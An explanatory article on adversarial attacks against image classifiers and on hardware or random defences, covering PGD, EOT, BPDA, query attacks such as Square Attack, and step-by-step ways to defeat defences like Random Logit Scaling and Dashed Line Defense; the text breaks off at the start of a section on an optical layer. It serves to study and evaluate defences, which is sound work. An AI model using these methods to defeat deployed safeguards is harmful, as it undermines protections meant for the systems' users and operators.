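# Hardware Randomness and Hidden Components as a Defence for Neural Networks

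## What the attacker knows, and why it matters

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, most of which are neural networks. These networks compute a label from a picture's pixels through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Such a network can match people on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Some researchers propose to protect it by making part of the computation random or unknown, for example with an optical layer whose weights nobody has measured, or an analog chip with electrical noise. How long that protection lasts depends on what the attacker can find out, and on whether the attack needs the missing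 information at all.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that such inputs are extremely rare among natural pictures yet lie close to virtually every one of them, much as there is a fraction close to any point on a line. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a linear sum, thousands of tiny changes that all shift the result in the same direction add up to a large change.

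The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images, it usually limits the change to each pixel. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so a common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108.

The per-pixel limit is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked pictures to a small group of people and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. Researchers still use the limit because it is exact, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend it on these grounds in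 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

Carlini and colleagues also explain why testing with random disturbances is no substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

### PGD, robust accuracy and adversarial training

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the model's error, which gives, for every pixel, how fast and in which direction the error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

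$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x^{t}$ the altered picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\nabla_{x} L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ takes any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from descending its negative.)

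Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, start from a random change to the image and take ten steps of 2/255, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. A pixel that starts at its original value and keeps moving in the same direction reaches that limit in four steps. The other six let the attack reverse a pixel's direction if its gradient changes sign.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated because a weaker one gives a higher accuracy. Even with a respectable attack such as 40-step PGD, accuracy tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack, which nobody has.

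The defence with the best record is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made during training. For $n$ training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the aim that Mądry and colleagues set comes to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta_i$ to each picture that increases the loss most. PGD approximates this maximum. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that minimise this worst loss on average over the training pictures. In 2017 the method gave 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues had raised that to 74% by 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 models from the public ranking RobustBench at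 a budget of 8/255 and lists 75.28% for the best model and 53.44% for the average.

Ordinary classifiers reach almost 100% accuracy on the same pictures when nobody attacks, so the problem is far from solved, and the partial solution has drawbacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that generating a ten-step attack for each batch makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation. Bunzel found that the robust models are also, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design.

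Those drawbacks make hardware defences appealing. Engineers who want fast, low-energy chips often accept inexact arithmetic. In analog in-memory computing, a chip stores the weights as electrical conductances and multiplies by letting current flow through them, which saves the energy of moving data back and forth. Noise makes the results imprecise, so *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) counts the technique as approximate computing. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) describes resistance to attack as an often overlooked benefit of the same noise. If this is right, a buyer who wanted only to save energy also gets robustness with nearly no extra sacrifice. The noise does reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but designers already retrain networks with artificial noise to recover much of the loss.

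### Four kinds of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. Plain PGD is an example, because computing the gradient requires the weights. For defences that use randomness, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not the draws themselves.

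A query attack uses only the model's outputs. The clearest case is Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, which reads the model's score for each class and otherwise treats the model as a sealed box. It begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, pushing each colour up or down by the full budget. Then it repeats a simple trial:

1. Pick a square at a random position and shift each colour inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget.
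2. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other.
3. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. The procedure uses no gradients. Some query attackers have even less information and see only the predicted label.

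A transfer attack is one that the attacker builds on one model and then uses against another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the researchers trained classifiers of handwritten digits on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, then attacked them using only the labels the services returned. They submitted 100 pictures, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, used the substitute to generate more pictures to submit, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, adversarial examples made on a simple substitute fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. Digits are an easy target, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, compared with about 0.03 under an 8/255 limit. But it worked without the attackers ever learning which technique Google was using. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports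 that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, can both serve as substitutes for every technique the study tried except decision trees.

Attacks are usually less effective when transferred from another model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against white-box ones. A hardware paper that reports only attacks transferred from an ordinary digital model is therefore reporting the easier test.

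An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and it may use any of the access just described. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, because existing attacks and their settings were tuned to existing defences. An adaptive attack can still be a poor one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

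### Two reasons an attack can fail

If PGD finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the budget and the model is robust on that input, or one exists and the search missed it. Both outcomes look the same in the published table.

Gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, means that the search fails because the defence has made the attacker's gradients useless, not because it has removed the adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* contains an early experiment that shows the difference. The researchers trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15, made by a one-step relative of PGD. When they attacked it at a budget of 0.4 using its own gradients, they succeeded 43.29% of the time, but examples made on a substitute succeeded 71.25% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge should never do worse than one without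 it, so the direct attack must have been missing examples that existed. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead and attacked at 0.3, the direct attack succeeded on 0.91% of inputs and the substitute on 1.31%. Two similarly low rates are what we would expect if the examples had really gone, although two failed attacks can't prove it.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish several causes of gradient masking. Gradients shatter when a defence contains steps with no usable slope, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. They become stochastic when the defence draws random numbers at run time, so a single gradient may point the wrong way. They vanish or explode when the computation is extremely deep. Cheap hardware introduces rounding and noise, which is a reason to suspect masking there from the start. Attackers can work around both in software. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation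 where the slope is missing, and EOT averages over many random runs.

The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients beat white-box attacks.
- An unlimited budget fails to bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget brings no more success.

Each of these signs is evidence that the search is broken, but their absence is weaker evidence that it works. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, yet other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for noise-based defences.

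### Keys and obscurity

The question of what a defender may keep secret is much older than neural networks. In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

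Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" here to refer to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not to the key. He argued that if many people hold a system that must stay secret, any engagement that one of them takes part in may compromise it, even if nobody betrays it. A chip on general sale is in much the same position.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Shannon's definition of a secrecy system gives another reason for the assumption, since it describes a family of transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$ from which the key selects one. If the family has only one member, there is no secrecy, because anyone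 who knows the system can reverse it. Protection comes from the enemy's uncertainty about which key was used. An enemy who can't tell which of three cipher types is in use can treat the type as part of the key, which only triples the number of possibilities.

A key is a secret that is too large to guess and that the defender can replace, and it is the only part of the system that must stay secret. Security through obscurity is protection that lasts only until the attacker learns how the system works. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that any secret is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say defenders can't reasonably assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, but a small secret is acceptable if the defender can replace it and attackers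 can't extract it through queries.

The comparison with ciphers overstates the defender's security in one respect. A nearly correct key to a good modern cipher produces nonsense, but an attacker can use a nearly correct copy of a classifier to make adversarial examples that work on the original. The attackers in the Amazon and Google experiments did this without recovering the weights. A hidden component could therefore be very large and replaceable and still protect very little, if attacks on an ordinary model also work on it.

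### What the attacker may lack

An attacker who has the full design of a defence may still be missing one of three things:

- A fixed hidden value, which the defender set once and keeps secret. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, the attacker knows every part of a detector except one string of secret bits.
- A fixed but undocumented distortion, which the device repeats identically every time but no data sheet describes. An example is a cheap multiplier circuit that always returns the same slightly wrong product for the same two numbers.
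- Noise drawn afresh on each run, such as the small fluctuation in an analog memory cell every time the chip reads it.

These differ mainly in how much the attacker gains from repeated access. An attacker with repeated access can study a hidden value that stays fixed. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a defence that adds one constant random vector to the model's output, which the attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An attacker without such access can still account for the uncertainty. The attacker in *Provable Adversarial Detection* treats the unknown bits as random draws from a mixture of plausible distributions.

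An attacker has to measure a fixed distortion to overcome it. An error built into a circuit's design is the same in every copy, so the attacker can measure one purchased chip and apply the results to the others. Manufacturing variation differs between chips, so the attacker has to measure each chip separately.

Fresh noise is the only one of the three that nobody, including the defender, can look up. Carlini and colleagues point out that it also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, provided its distribution is public. But an attacker who runs the same input a thousand times can estimate the average output well, despite learning nothing about the next draw.

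Real devices combine fixed and changing noise. Lammie and colleagues describe an analog chip with programming noise, which enters once when the chip stores its weights, and read noise, which is new at every operation. An attacker who averages many runs removes most of the read noise from the estimate. The programming noise is the same in every run, so the attacker can measure it.

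## Random defences in software and the attacks that averaged them out

Adding randomness to a neural network takes only a few lines of software, and by 2018 several research groups had proposed it as a defence. That year the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that reported resistance to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences within the limits each paper had set for an attacker. They defeated all three of the defences that used randomness.

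### Pruning, resizing and padding

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly alters a network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. On every run, SAP sets some activations to zero, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. This slightly reduces accuracy on clean pictures. An attacker who computes a gradient gets it for one thinned-out network, but the next run will use a different one.

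Random resizing and padding changes the picture without modifying the network. It resizes a picture of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330, then surrounds it with blank pixels at a random offset to make 331 × 331. A picture resized to $r$ × $r$ pixels has $(332-r)^2$ possible positions, which gives 12,528 patterns summed over all sizes. A perturbation that works in one pattern may fail in another.

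The inventors of both defences tested them against attacks that were too weak. For SAP they tried only an attack that takes a single step along the gradient of a single run. For resizing and padding they used a stronger attack, which optimised each perturbation against a small, fixed set of patterns. The network still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack on a wider choice of patterns as "computationally impossible".

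### Averaging gradients with EOT

Athalye and colleagues broke both defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye had helped to develop a year earlier. Instead of attacking one run of the defence, EOT attacks the average over all possible runs. Let $t$ be one random transformation, drawn from the defence's distribution $T$, and let $f$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise or lower. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

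$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Draw $k$ fresh random settings of the defence.
2. Run the current altered picture through each and compute its gradient.
3. Average the $k$ gradients and take one ordinary PGD step along the result.
4. Discard the settings and draw new ones for the next step.

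The fresh draws matter because the earlier attack on resizing and padding used the same few patterns throughout, so its perturbations fitted those patterns and failed on others. With EOT, accuracy dropped from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 of the full colour range (about 8/255). The attack also made the network output a wrong label chosen in advance for every picture.

Ten runs per step were enough to defeat SAP, whose accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attackers also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. To check that the perturbations did not just fool the network on a lucky run, Athalye and colleagues repeated the count with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the network is wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy stayed below 10% with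 SAP and at 0% with resizing and padding.

The number of possible patterns mattered little. Carlini and colleagues explain that an exponentially large space of random choices need not make an attack exponentially harder, because a perturbation that works on a moderate number of those choices often works on the rest.

### Replacing steps that have no slope with BPDA

Averaging does not help when every run returns a gradient of zero. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

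Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker compute an approximate gradient through a defence that includes a step with no slope. In the forward pass, the attacker runs the picture through the real defence and records the output. In the backward pass, which carries the error back from the output to the pixels, the attacker replaces the step that has no slope with a smooth function that gives similar values. For thermometer encoding, this function has a ramp in place of each jump. For a filter that returns nearly the same picture it received, the attacker can leave the filter out of the backward pass.

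The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps. The attack must still use the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

BPDA reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network from a reported 50% to 0%. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The combined network had been trained on examples made with a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

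The third random defence rebuilt each picture before classifying it, either by dropping random pixels and filling in the gaps or by replacing small patches with patches from clean pictures. Its inventors reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and called the attacker's ignorance of the random draw "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to handle the rebuilding and EOT to handle the random draw, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

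The table gives the remaining accuracy for all nine defences. Where the inventors had combined a defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

| Defence | What hides the gradient | Test pictures | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Steps without slope | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture | Steps without slope, plus randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
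| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Steps without slope | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very deep computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Very deep computation | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | 15% |

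Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and Defense-GAN partly. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use an image-generating model to redraw the input before classifying it. Defense-GAN does this with an imprecise search, which made many of the attackers' examples fail. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients stayed within about a percentage point of the accuracy their inventors had claimed.

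### How many runs the attacker needs

A small calculation shows why ten runs can be enough, and what it would take to make them too few. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and each run returns that value plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The noise is then ten times larger than the signal. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker just needs to know whether the true value is positive. The average of $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{n}$, and if the errors follow a normal distribution,

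$$P(\text{sign correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{10/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. One run gives the right sign 54% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin. A hundred runs give 84%, and 400 give 98%. The number of runs grows with the square of the noise. If the defender doubles the standard deviation to 20, the attacker needs 1,600 runs for the same 98%. The defender's own predictions have to survive the extra noise too.

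The result depends on several assumptions, and averaging fails when they do:

- The errors must average to zero. If the defence adds a constant −2 to every gradient, the average settles at −1, and more runs only make the attacker surer of the wrong sign.
- The errors must be independent between runs. Suppose part of the error, with a standard deviation of 6, is the same in every run, and only the remainder, with a standard deviation of 8, changes. The total is still 10, but averaging can't remove the fixed part, and the attacker never gets above 57%.
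- The errors must have a finite variance. With some distributions that produce frequent extreme values, the average of a thousand runs is as erratic as a single run.
- There must be a perturbation within the budget that fools the model on most draws. If there is none, the averaged attack fails because the model really is robust.

The attacker doesn't need 400 runs at every step. If PGD takes 400 very small steps with one run each, and the true gradient barely changes along the way, an average of 216 steps will go the right way and 184 the wrong way. The chance that right steps outnumber wrong ones is about 94%, so most of the averaging happens across steps.

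In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether real attacks behave like this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They took five random defences that others had broken with EOT and attacked them again with a single run per step, adjusting only the number and size of the steps. The attack on SAP succeeded on 100% of inputs after 500 gradient computations, compared with 5,000 in the original attack. The attack on resizing and padding succeeded on 100% after 200, compared with 30,000. Attacks on the other three succeeded on 96% to 99%. The attack that the inventors of resizing and padding had called impossible therefore needed no special averaging and far fewer than one computation for each of the 12,528 patterns.

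More elaborate randomness held out longer. BaRT, a defence from 2019, chooses randomly among 25 kinds of image transformation and randomises the settings of each. Nobody broke it for three years. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) attributes part of its reputation to a weak test. BaRT's inventors had attacked it with BPDA, which uses approximate gradients, because many of its transformations have no usable gradient. The approximation was poor, and an attack with exact gradients of the transformations did better. A failed BPDA attack may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a bad approximation.

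### Trying the same input again

Fresh noise also lets an attacker succeed without gradients, by submitting the same altered picture until it fools the model. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic model, which gives the same answer every time. But if the picture fools a random model with probability 0.1 on each independent try, $N$ tries will fool it at least once with probability $1-0.9^{N}$, which is about 90% for 22 tries.

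In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They demonstrated it on a classifier that adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, a method that can also come with a proof of robustness. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, grouped the results into votes, and calculated how accuracy changes as an attacker retries. Accuracy declined with every further attempt for the random version, even with the usual 100 copies per vote, but stayed flat for a version that used the same noise patterns every time.

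The probability in this calculation applies to a single input. If a model is wrong on 10% of altered pictures, it may be wrong a tenth of the time on each picture, or always wrong on a tenth of them and always right on the rest. Retrying the same picture helps only in the first case, and only if the attacker benefits from a single success and loses little by failing. Someone trying to get one piece of malware past a filter may be in that position, but someone who has to fool a camera at a particular moment gets one try.

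Taking a vote reduces the danger, but it makes the model's wrong answers steadier as well as its right ones. If each noisy copy has a 10% chance of a wrong label, a majority of 100 copies will practically never be wrong. If the attacker finds a perturbation that fools 60% of copies, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether the randomness had been doing anything useful against white-box attacks. They took three random defences, fixed the seed (the number that determines a program's "random" draws), and ran PGD against both versions:

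- For the voting classifier, the two versions became equally robust once each vote used about five copies.
- For a defence that adds noise and then nudges the picture towards what its model considers likely, the two were nearly identical.
- For DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it again with an image-generating model, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the random version.

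Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise rather than from randomness. That still leaves a 21-point gap to explain. Three noise patterns are enough to close it, so a large supply of unpredictable noise can't be the reason. An attacker who knows the three patterns could compute the gradient under each and average them, so the 88% may be partly due to an attack that worked poorly against changing noise.

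### Why training for the noise removes the protection

Random defences have a cost in ordinary use, since a network that has never seen its inputs resized or blurred makes more mistakes on them. Designers therefore train the network on pictures that have gone through the defence. Gao and colleagues show that this works against the purpose of the defence. If the network $F$ gives the same answer with and without the random transformation $t_\theta$,

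$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad\text{for every draw } \theta \text{ and every input } x,$$

then attacking the defended network is the same as attacking the undefended one. They call this property invariance, and the training exists to produce it.

Their worked example has one-number inputs in two classes. Inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution around 1, inputs of class −1 follow one around −1, and both have standard deviation 1. The best classifier looks at the sign. The attacker may move an input by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ before classification. The formulas of Gao and colleagues give the following values for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1:

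| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained for the shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. Adding the defence raises it, adapting the classifier lowers it, and taking a vote to remove the remaining randomness returns it exactly to its starting value. They prove that, in their setting, robustness strictly decreases as the classifier adapts to the randomness, and they found the same tendency in experiments with photographs.

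The middle column counts all inputs, as robust accuracy usually does, and by that measure the random shift never helps. The shift raises the surviving share only because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right in the first place, and the inputs it loses are mostly borderline ones on which an attack would have succeeded anyway. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, attributes the observed robustness of such defences to errors that the randomness introduces.

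A one-dimensional example can't prove that every random defence must fail, and the theorem concerns random changes to the input. The paper suggests more promising uses of randomness, such as choosing at random among models that solve separate parts of a problem and don't share weaknesses. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious when a designer reports that retraining has made a network fully tolerant of its own noise.

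### The contest over models that can only be queried

Gao and colleagues make an exception for attackers who can only query a model and can make few queries. Noise disturbs such an attacker's search, and averaging it out takes extra queries that the attacker may not have. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already given the same explanation for the good results of random defences against query attacks. Several defences from 2026 are designed for this situation. They change the scores that a model returns but not its predicted label, so they don't reduce its accuracy.

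Random Logit Scaling (RLS) is the simplest. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all logits by one random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. If the true probabilities of two classes are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the returned ones satisfy

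$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}$$

A class that is three times as likely as another appears 1.7 times as likely when $m$ is 0.5 and 59,049 times as likely when $m$ is 10. The order of the classes never changes. But Square Attack keeps a random change if the correct class's lead shrinks, so it will keep useless changes that coincide with a small $m$.

On a CIFAR-10 network, RLS with $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000 cut the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 43%, with 10,000 queries allowed and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that repeated each query several times and averaged the scores, which is EOT for an attacker without gradients. Ten repeats per trial still gave 43%, but 25 repeats gave 76%. Raising the plain attack's allowance from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added only about two points, which they take as a sign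 of genuine robustness. The adaptive result suggests instead that the plain attack had got stuck while adversarial examples still existed.

Averaging may not even be necessary. The same $m$ multiplies every logit, so it cancels from the ratio

$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three largest logits. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the two leading classes tie, and an attacker who receives the scaled logits can compute it from a single reply. A search that lowers this ratio in place of the usual lead would see no noise from $m$. How well it would succeed is a matter for experiment, but the tests with averaging probably overstate what RLS costs a well-informed attacker.

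Dashtbani and colleagues also attacked Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence that uses no randomness. AAA alters the returned scores so that the correct class's lead appears to grow in places where it really shrinks. An attacker who always tries to reduce the lead gets stuck at a local minimum. Their PendulumAttack escapes by searching for changes that increase the apparent lead after $k$ failed trials in a row, then switching back after another $k$ failures. With $k$ = 10, the success rate against the wavy version of AAA rose from 46% to 81%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

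Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used much the same reversing tactic against AAA and then designed a defence to withstand it. Dashed Line Defense (DLD) divides the possible values of the lead into intervals of width τ. Within an interval that begins at $b$, it reports a true lead $L$ as one of two values:

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

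As the true lead falls, the high value falls and the low value rises. The interval is divided into many narrow bands that alternate between the two values, and the attacker receives the value for the band that contains $L$.

With the published settings of τ = 6 and $h$ = 0.3, a true lead of 7.5 appears as 8.85. If the attacker finds a change that reduces the true lead to 7.35, which falls in a low band, the lead appears as about 7.40 and the attacker keeps the change. A further improvement to 6.9 appears as 7.53, which looks worse, so the attacker rejects it. Only a jump below 6, into the next interval, lets the search continue. If the attacker reverses direction, the two values exchange roles.

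Fu and colleagues analyse a version that chooses between the two values at random for each query, but they advise against using it. An attacker can repeat a query until both values have appeared, which a fixed rule would prevent, and then know that the larger one is $L_{\text{high}}$, a reliable guide. Fu and colleagues put the expected number of queries at five when both values are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, since the first query reveals one value and the other takes two more on average.

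The fixed rule also has a similar weakness. Within an interval, all the low values lie below $b + h\tau$ and all the high values lie above it, so anyone who knows τ and $h$ can tell from a single reply which formula applied and solve it for the true lead. For example, the reply of 7.53 is less than 7.8, so it is a low value, and the true lead is 6 + (7.8 − 7.53)/0.3 = 6.9. DLD therefore protects against an informed attacker only if τ and $h$ are secret and can't be worked out from the replies.

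The adaptive tests of DLD did not include this inversion. On an ImageNet network with the defence, 76.4% of pictures survived the ordinary Square Attack, 77.7% survived the reversing tactic, and 66.3% survived the most damaging variant, which sometimes accepts changes that look worse. That variant is a poor attack in general, since 61.5% of pictures survived it even on the undefended network, where only 3.1% survived the ordinary attack. The 66.3% is therefore weak evidence for the defence.

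The newest of these proposals, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), also gives up randomness, because attackers can average away random noise but not a consistent error. For each query, the defence computes the true gradient of the lead, then searches for nearby scores whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the predicted label, limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5, and adds about 15% to the running time.

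On one ImageNet network, Gradient Confusion cut the success rate of Square Attack from 98% to 34% within 1,000 queries. Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks. EOT with ten repeats succeeded on 24% of pictures and PendulumAttack on 30%. They report 30% as the worst case, although the plain Square Attack did better than both. EOT was bound to do worse, because Gradient Confusion is deterministic and returns the same output for all ten repeats, which wastes nine of every ten queries. The researchers took both attacks from work on other defences, and neither exploits how Gradient Confusion works. How well it would withstand an attack designed for it is still unknown.

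The table compares success rates for Square Attack and its most successful adapted form. Query limits and networks differ between rows, so the rates are best compared within each row.

| Defence and test | No defence | Plain attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, CIFAR-10 (Dashtbani and colleagues) | 100% | 46% | 81%, reversing |
| AAA, ImageNet (Fu and colleagues) | 97% | 38% | 59%, reversing |
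| Random Logit Scaling, CIFAR-10 (Dashtbani and colleagues) | 100% | 43% | 76%, averaging 25 replies |
| Dashed Line Defense, ImageNet (Fu and colleagues) | 97% | 24% | 34%, accepting worse steps |
| Gradient Confusion, ImageNet (Javeri and colleagues) | 98% | 34% | 30%, reversing |

These defences don't change any predicted label, so every adversarial example still works. Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods don't protect against attackers who use only the label. Such attacks typically need thousands of queries, while attacks that use scores need dozens, so altering the scores can still make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Altering the scores gives no protection against transfer attacks, which need only one query per adversarial example.

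## An optical layer with unknown random weights

The French company LightOn put a component inside the network whose weights nobody knows, including the network's owner, rather than disguising the model's scores as other defences do. This component, the company's optical processing unit (OPU), multiplies numbers by shining a laser through a material that scatters light, and the material's microscopic structure determines the weights. The weights are random but fixed, so an attacker learns nothing new by averaging many runs. LightOn researchers called this parameter obfuscation and described the resulting network as robust "by design".

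### How the layer works

In *Don't take it lightly*, a paper about reading the device's output, Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) describe the hardware. It handles an input in three steps:

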